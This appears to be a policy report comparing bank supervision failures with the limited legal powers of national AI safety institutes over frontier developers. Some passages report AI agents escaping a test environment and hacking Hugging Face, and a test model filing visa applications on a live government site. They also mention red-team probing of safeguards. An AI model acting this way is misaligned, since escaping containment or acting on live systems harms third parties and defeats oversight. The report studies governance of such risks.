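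Federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank, and state examiners often raised the rating afterward. The gap was widest in the score for management, which leaves the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital when federal examiners were in charge. Both groups applied the same rules, so these differences came from the examiners themselves.

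State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and where their departments lacked money and trained staff. The 2012 version of the paper had also attributed leniency to the influence of local industry. The 2013 version found no support for corruption-based explanations, such as examiners being lenient with banks that might later hire them.

The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), objected to the earlier version. It argued that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, so one side rarely decides a rating alone, and that a harsher rating is not necessarily a correct one. But consultation should bring the ratings closer together, so it cannot easily explain such a large gap. The second objection is more serious. Agarwal and colleagues' best answer is that banks were more likely to fail later if state examiners had rated them much more gently than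 federal examiners had. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the federal examiners were often seeing real problems.

CSBS also pointed to official reports on failed banks, which concluded that examiners had identified the risks reasonably well, but that managers had often ignored the warnings and regulators had not always insisted that they act. That criticism closely fits the best-known American bank failure of recent years.

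### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, roughly tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, but accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its regulatory capital. It still counted as well capitalised, so the mandatory restrictions of prompt corrective action did not apply. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

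The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank and blamed the bank's board and managers first. It also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough about the ones they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had criticised its planning for sudden withdrawals in late 2021. In 2022 they began drafting an informal agreement requiring improvements, but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed. They did not issue a finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022.

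According to KQED, the review also concluded that looser rules adopted in 2019 and a less assertive culture had let the bank's problems worsen. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes a passage saying that stricter rules might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient.

Michael Barr, who led the review, had replaced the official who oversaw the 2019 changes, so he had some reason to emphasise those changes. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded that supervisors had identified problems at the bank and had not escalated their response in time.

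### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main share index. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of the cash it had reported probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. The *Financial Times* had been publishing doubts about its accounts since 2015.

The German financial supervisor, BaFin, had full authority over Wirecard's banking subsidiary. But it had classified the parent company as a technology business rather than a financial holding company, so it did not supervise the whole group as it would a bank. That classification was disputed after Wirecard collapsed.

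BaFin's authority over the parent company's published accounts was also limited. German law assigned the initial examination of a listed company's accounts to a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), which relied on the company's cooperation. BaFin could take over if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had substantial doubts about the panel's work. In February 2019, BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018, but it did not take over the examination before Wirecard collapsed.

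BaFin acted faster against Wirecard's critics. That same month it banned investors for two months from opening or increasing bets against Wirecard's shares. In April it filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists and short sellers, whom it suspected of manipulating the share price. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, published a peer review of the German system in November 2020. ESMA criticised FREP for not selecting Wirecard's accounts for examination between 2016 and 2018, despite allegations in the press, and for showing too little scepticism in the examinations it did carry out. ESMA also found that BaFin and FREP disagreed about who should deal with suspected fraud, and that strict confidentiality rules may have made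 it harder for them to share information. It raised concerns about BaFin's independence from the finance ministry. The review concentrated on the supervision of accounts. ESMA had endorsed the 2019 ban on bets against Wirecard, so it was not a neutral judge of that decision.

### No power, unused power and the wrong question

Supervision can fail because the supervisor has no power to get the evidence or act on it. FREP could not force Wirecard to open its books. The accounting firm KPMG had the same problem when Wirecard's supervisory board hired it for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify most of the profits that Wirecard attributed to business with outside partners, partly because those partners had not cooperated. Legislation can fix this kind of failure. In 2021 Germany passed a law that ended FREP's role and let BaFin examine listed companies' accounts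 directly.

Supervisors can also fail to use their powers. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had access to the records and the legal power to demand changes, but they were slow to demand them. More powers would not have helped much. Mandatory deadlines and protection for staff who press a complaint can help, but the deadlines in prompt corrective action were never triggered at Silicon Valley Bank.

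Finally, a supervisor can use its powers to investigate the wrong question. BaFin investigated who was attacking Wirecard's share price when it needed to know whether the company's money existed. More powers alone would not have changed what it chose to investigate. A second authority with access to the same evidence might have changed the focus, as federal examiners sometimes did when they took over from state examiners.

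The causes can overlap. BaFin had limited authority over Wirecard's accounts, but it also did not use its right to take over the examination, and it pursued Wirecard's critics. It is therefore hard to say how much the legal gap alone contributed.

### What could carry over to AI testing

All the supervisors in the statistical studies had legal access to the banks, so the researchers could only compare more scrutiny with less. They did not measure what a bank would show inspectors it could turn away. The banks with the most to hide would have had the strongest reason to refuse. KPMG's experience at Wirecard shows how an inquiry can stall without compulsory access, but it is a single case.

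Some of these results probably apply to AI developers, because they depend more on a firm's incentives than on its product. Banks corrected their reports when inspectors read their internal files, and a developer may likewise prefer to keep worrying test results private. Banks reduced their risks before a review they knew was coming. A developer that knows when and how an institute will test its model could prepare similarly. State examiners were lenient in places with high unemployment, and a government that wants to attract AI companies could be lenient when it tests their models.

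The effects are unlikely to be the same size in AI, because banking is unusually easy to measure. Banks follow common accounting standards, so a loan that is 90 days overdue means much the same at one bank as at another. AI evaluators have no common unit for how dangerous a model is, so two institutes could describe the same test results quite differently.

Banking also has long records of losses. Portugal's credit register covers almost every loan to a company. Most loans are repaid or default within a few years, so an examiner who called a loan bad eventually learns whether that was right. AI institutes worry most about rare or unprecedented harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. An evaluator who judges a model safe may never learn whether the judgment was right or the model just never reached someone who would misuse it.

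Bank supervisors can also learn from repeated inspection. The Bank of Italy inspected about 77 mutual banks a year, and they were similar enough to compare. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that matter for safety. Even if an institute inspected all of these companies every year, it would have too few cases to measure the effect of its inspections the way researchers did for banks.

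## What can an AI safety institute make a developer do?

Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, France, India and Australia have all created AI safety institutes. None gave its institute the power to license a developer, demand its records, inspect its offices, order it to change a model or fine it. The institutes work with public models and what developers agree to share. The EU AI Office has more power because it enforces the EU AI Act.

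### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up by administrative decision rather than by statute, so a prime minister can move, merge or close it without a new Act of Parliament.

The AI Security Institute's place in government is already unclear. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, abolished its department in 2026, and by September ministers had admitted that parts of the department had still not been reassigned, according to Koopman (2026), *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. On 30 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on a website that still listed the institute as part of the abolished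 department.

Developers don't need permission to release a model in Britain, so AISI has no licence to refuse or withdraw. It has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. No statute entitles it to see a company's training records or internal test results, or to interview its engineers.

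The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot give orders or impose penalties, and it has not asked for the power to do so. In October 2026 it set out the safety practices it thinks developers most urgently need. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort.

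The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives British ministers one relevant power, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

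### The US centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers predate the second renaming, and most writing about it uses the name CAISI.

CAISI is part of NIST, whose standards are voluntary unless another law adopts them. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on testing methods. None of these tasks gives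 it the power to require anything of a company.

Nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. When the US government used export controls to cut off Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the Commerce Department, of which NIST is a part, formally made the decision. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. A government can therefore have an expert tester and a strong legal power without using the test results to decide when to exercise that power.

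Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would do so and would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but its work would stay much the same, and developers could still refuse to take part.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. By that estimate, AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI. It also has more than three times as many staff.

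CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still serving as CAISI's acting director.

### Seven other institutes

South Korea gave its institute a statutory basis. Article 12 of its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister operate an AI safety research institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. The article gives the institute no authority over companies, so a developer that turned its researchers away would not break it. The minister has that authority under Article 40, and can demand materials from a firm, send officials to inspect it, and order it to stop or correct a violation. The institute can advise the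 minister on a developer's safety measures.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI but sets no penalty for refusing, so it gives the country's AI safety institute no statutory power.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 within the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. A bill to regulate high-impact AI systems was then before Parliament, but it died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. In 2024, Singapore instead gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

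France announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025. It coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, and has no separate legal identity. Its members keep any powers they already had in their own fields, but joining gave them no new powers over AI developers. India announced its institute the same month and spread the work across universities and research bodies. Australia followed in November 2025, announcing an institute in its industry department with A$29.9 million in funding. The Australian institute is meant to test models and advise the regulators that enforce existing law.

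### What developers agree to provide

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two, both memorandums of understanding, in August 2024. The memorandums let the institute receive major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Such a memorandum normally records what each side intends to do and creates no duties that a court would enforce.

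On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

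Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. A commercial model may refuse to explain how to make a toxin even though it has the capability, and a criminal might find a way around the refusal. Evaluators who see only the refusal cannot tell whether the model could have answered. They can measure what the model is able to do by testing a version without safeguards, and they can attack the commercial version to find out how well its safeguards hold.

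The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where government specialists can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. A company could not do this alone. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the earlier agreements were also voluntary, and that an industry association welcomed CAISI's role in working with companies voluntarily.

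The public knows these arrangements only in outline. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

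Britain also relies on memorandums. The one its government signed with OpenAI in July 2025 states that it is voluntary and not legally binding. The AI Security Institute says it has since signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

### If a company says no

No British or American statute penalises a developer for declining to sign such an agreement or for leaving one.

If a company has shared three models with AISI and decides not to share the fourth, AISI can ask again or tell ministers. Once the model is on sale, AISI can test the public version like any other customer, but it cannot see a version without safeguards, and any dangerous ability it finds will already be available to customers. By contrast, a bank that refused its supervisor's demand could lose its permission to do business.

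The company could also cooperate only in part. It might offer five days when the evaluators wanted thirty, or share the model but not its own test results. AISI would have to accept those terms or go without access, and if it pressed too hard, it could lose access to the next model. A bank examiner does not have to bargain this way, because the bank cannot end the relationship and stay in business.

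Political pressure could still hurt a developer that refuses, and the US government's action against Anthropic showed developers that officials can use other powers. These risks may well keep most companies cooperating, but they do not entitle an institute to any particular document.

### From access to results

When a developer agrees to share a model before release, it chooses which version to provide and when. In most tests the model stays on the developer's servers, and the institute's staff use it remotely. The two sides agree on how long access will last, which safeguards will be off and what information must stay confidential.

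The evaluators start with automated tests, which put large sets of questions to the model and score its answers. AISI wrote a program for this, called Inspect, which is free for anyone to use. Other tests give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Specialists in fields such as biology also question the model themselves. Another group tests the safeguards by looking for wording that makes the model answer requests it should refuse.

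A score means little alone, so evaluators compare it with the scores of earlier models or human experts. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. o1 solved 18 of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the older models solved 14. The comparison measured progress, but not how much real damage someone could do with o1. The two institutes cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

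The evaluators then report what they found to the developer, which may fix a weakness and ask them to test again. The developer decides whether the fix is good enough and when to release the model.

A bank examiner's finding can trigger automatic restrictions, such as the American ban on paying dividends when a bank's capital falls too low. But no British or American law attaches a consequence to an AI safety institute's finding, however serious.

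AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer on Westminster Brief. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on still-unreleased models. The totals are not directly comparable, because AISI counted models and CAISI counted evaluations.

### Who sees the findings

The developer sees the results first, and parts of the government see them too. In Britain, AISI informs policymakers at home and in allied countries. In the United States, specialists from several agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that White House officials could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the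 closer relationship could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

The public sees much less. AISI publishes a general *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which ministers use to inform policy and guide their work with developers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers publish some findings in the documents that accompany a new model. Transformer reports that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This difference may reflect the companies' choices about what to publish as much as the quality of the two institutes' work.

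In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The halt was not complete, since NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June. NIST also lists a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

An institute also needs the developer's consent to share results abroad. AISI and CAISI have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, but a developer's secrets remain confidential. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. British bank supervisors have a statute that governs such sharing, but AISI does not, so it needs terms that the developer will accept.

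### What British ministers and MPs have said

Answering the July 2025 question about statutory powers for AISI, Clark said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Under this approach, the medicines regulator regulates an AI system that diagnoses patients, and the Financial Conduct Authority regulates one that sells loans. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the argument in an answer on Westminster Brief and described AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

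The approach works less well for harm that occurs before a product reaches users. Rough describes how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked another company, Hugging Face. No hospital or bank was using the model in that test, so no hospital or bank regulator would have been watching. AISI wrote in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

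Ministers briefly sounded more open to intervening. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

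On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work invaluable but concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from the developer's.

Bank supervisors have a legal tool for each of these problems, such as the American 36-hour rule for reporting computer incidents. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to obtain models and halt deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had likewise concluded in July that AISI was technically strong but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement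 gap, says top research group* (2026).

American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, which the committee and Reynolds both consider a difficulty. British law can still apply to foreign-owned firms. A foreign bank, for example, needs permission to take deposits in Britain. But Reynolds worries that an AI developer might respond to a similar requirement by keeping its models out of the country.

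### The six powers compared

The table compares the nine institutes with the PRA, which supervises British banks. It also shows where another part of the same government holds a related power.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | South Korea's institute | Institutes in Japan, Canada, Singapore, France, India and Australia | PRA (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written into law? | No | No | Yes, in the AI Basic Act | No law gives them power over developers | Yes |
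| To license | No | No | No | No | Yes; a bank needs its permission to open |
| To demand information | No; developers share by agreement | No; developers share by agreement | No; the science minister can | No | Yes |
| To enter and examine | No | No | No; the science minister can send officials | No | Yes; it can also appoint investigators and outside experts |
| To give orders | No; it advises | No; the Commerce Department can impose export controls | No; the science minister can | No | Yes; it can restrict or cancel a bank's permission |
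| To punish | No | No | No; the science minister can impose fines | No | Yes; the law sets no maximum fine |
| To share findings abroad | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Yes, on conditions set by statute |

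## What did the turn to security missions in 2025 change?

The British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 and gave them a stronger focus on national security. Neither institute gained any power over developers. In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use new models. It acted mainly through the White House and the Commerce Department's export controls, and its testing centre had a minor role.

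### Two new names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected priorities the institute had always had. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would test models from any country.

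Kyle said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech, or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which his department addressed elsewhere. The government had described a broader task when it launched the institute in November 2023, promising to explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI. Loss of control stayed on the agenda. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that harm might come from models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them.

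In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that had led to the American institute's creation. The institute survived, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation and towards innovation. CAISI's new mission focused more on foreign models and on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

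The centre continued to test models, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for public comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. Both institutes had already worked on cybersecurity, having jointly tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024.

Ministers called the British change a sharper focus. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, welcomed the prospect of the British institute examining military uses of AI, but warned that it might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and clear systems before they were ready. Khlaaf argued that frontier models have security flaws that are hard to patch, and that evaluations should be insulated from partnerships with industry.

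Khlaaf's point about independence is hard for ministers to answer. Kyle described the institute's work as rooted in its partnerships with leading developers, and the institute needed those partnerships because the renaming gave it no right to access their models.

### Secrets and government contracts

Governments can influence developers without a new statute because they know things that developers do not. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked federal agencies to design a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30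 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret criteria, and have to approach the government to find out. The firm also warns that if enough companies take part, the voluntary scheme could become a standard that others feel pressure to follow.

The order did little to increase CAISI's influence. It gave an intelligence agency the decision on covered models, while NIST, CAISI's parent body, had only a consulting role in designing the scheme.

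Governments are also large customers. In February 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about military uses of its models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, says the designation effectively banned federal agencies and contractors from doing business with the company. The EFF estimates that this would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. However, a court issued a preliminary injunction against the designation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

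### The export-control letter

Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

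The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one to keep all foreigners away from an AI model.

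The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit because the ban also covered people such as nurses in Canada and software engineers in France.

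It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Suppose an engineer in Toronto types a question to Fable and reads the answer. The model stays on its server, and the engineer never receives its code or its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

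The government could reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign developer could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. It could also reply that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might themselves count as controlled technology.

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay that examined the letter's actual grounds, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay noted that the department's own interpretation does not count merely potential access to a technology as a release, and that the letter targeted the models themselves without identifying any dangerous answers. These are strong objections, though no court had settled the matter when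 the essay appeared.

The facts were disputed, as well as the law. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. It said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. British and American officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

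On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Requests that were hard to refuse

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to about 20 customers whom the government had approved. The administration had requested this limit, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were picking customers with no law, process or oversight.

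In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was deciding which companies could use the latest frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' AI releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also called participation voluntary.

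The report and the denial may both be accurate, because choosing a model's early customers is different from approving its public release. Executive Order 14409 provides for developers to "collaborate" with the government in selecting trusted partners, but it gives officials no veto. A developer could therefore reject the government's list without violating the order, though it would know that the Commerce Department had recently forced a competitor's models offline within hours.

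In September, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The government's language became stronger in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model did this after a practice version of the form failed to load. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

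*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described this as a mandate, but the task force announced no new rule to support it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, on 15 October, and that one of its leaders still had to build the reporting system. The following day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents. Some state laws require developers to report certain incidents, but the task force does not enforce them.

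The 36-hour rule for American banks specifies which incidents banks must report, when the 36 hours begin and whom to notify. The task force's statement left AI developers to decide much of this. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### How a bank supervisor's order differs

The table compares a formal order to an American bank with the letter to Anthropic and with the White House's requests.

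| | Cease-and-desist order to a bank | Export-control letter to Anthropic | White House requests to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Section 1818 of Title 12 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations, though critics dispute that they apply | None needed to ask |
| Grounds | A notice sets out the alleged facts | The letter cited legal provisions, but the government did not publish its evidence | No formal findings required |
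| Hearing beforehand | Yes, unless the agency issues a temporary order | No | No |
| Publication | The agency must normally publish a final order | The letter was private until Bloomberg published it | No duty to publish |
| Challenge | The bank can go to a federal appeals court | A customer sued, but the Act limits ordinary court review | There is no order to appeal against |

Temporary orders to American banks are just as fast, so speed alone does not explain the difference. A bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend such an order. A British regulator that restricts a firm's permission immediately must give written reasons and tell the firm about its right to go to the Upper Tribunal.

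Export law offers less protection because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the general federal statute on judicial review of agencies. The customer who sued over the letter, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Act. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes that Congress require an independently validated finding and a written determination before any such restriction can continue.

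Bank supervisors also use informal pressure. Examiners' ratings are confidential, and a bank may change its business after a private conversation that no court will review. Critics of "reputation risk" examinations complained about this. But if a bank refuses an informal request, its supervisor must either drop the matter or start a formal process in which the bank can defend itself. A developer that refuses a White House request has no such process. The government might do nothing, cancel a contract or use a legal power designed for another purpose.

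### Secret findings

Some secrecy is useful in testing. A published set of questions about biological weapons might help someone build such a weapon, and developers could train their models to do well on a cybersecurity test if they knew its contents.

But classified findings are hard for outsiders to check. Executive Order 14409 lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not require them to publish anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing either. If the NSA decided that a model was too weak at hacking to need review, outside scientists could not repeat the tests to see whether the agency had missed something.

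Security work also complicates cooperation with other countries. Kyle promised that Britain would share its institute's research with allies. The institute can easily share a general testing method, but it can share classified results only with people who have security clearance, in countries whose governments have agreed to protect them. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence for decades, so their institutes can exchange such results more easily than most. A university-based institute such as Singapore's may have few staff who could receive them.

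An institute that cannot see the evidence might receive only a conclusion, such as that a model is dangerous. It would then have to trust the government that sent it, or run its own tests without knowing which questions had exposed the danger. Foreign developers may be reluctant to help, because submitting a model to an American intelligence agency could, Ropes & Gray warns, raise national security concerns in their home countries.

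## How reliable has voluntary access to AI models been?

From mid-2024 to August 2026, leading American developers gave AISI many of their models before release, sometimes in versions that customers never saw. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other models. Developers have also largely decided for themselves when to disclose accidents that happened during testing.

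### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. At Bletchley Park that November, the three companies, Meta and several others backed a plan for governments to test new models before release. The plan did not specify how early testers should receive a model, how long they should have it or which version they should get.

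In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks before releasing a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Suitable evaluators under the commitments include independent experts, a company's home government, and other bodies its government considers appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the pledge, read literally, gave AISI no claim of its own to access their models.

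Critics questioned whether companies were keeping their Bletchley promise to allow testing before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute a model before release, and that Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Two months later Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it.

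Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told *Time* that AISI had received it only after the release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments left companies to judge what was appropriate, so both sides could defend their reading, and no authority was responsible for deciding which was right.

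### The access AISI received

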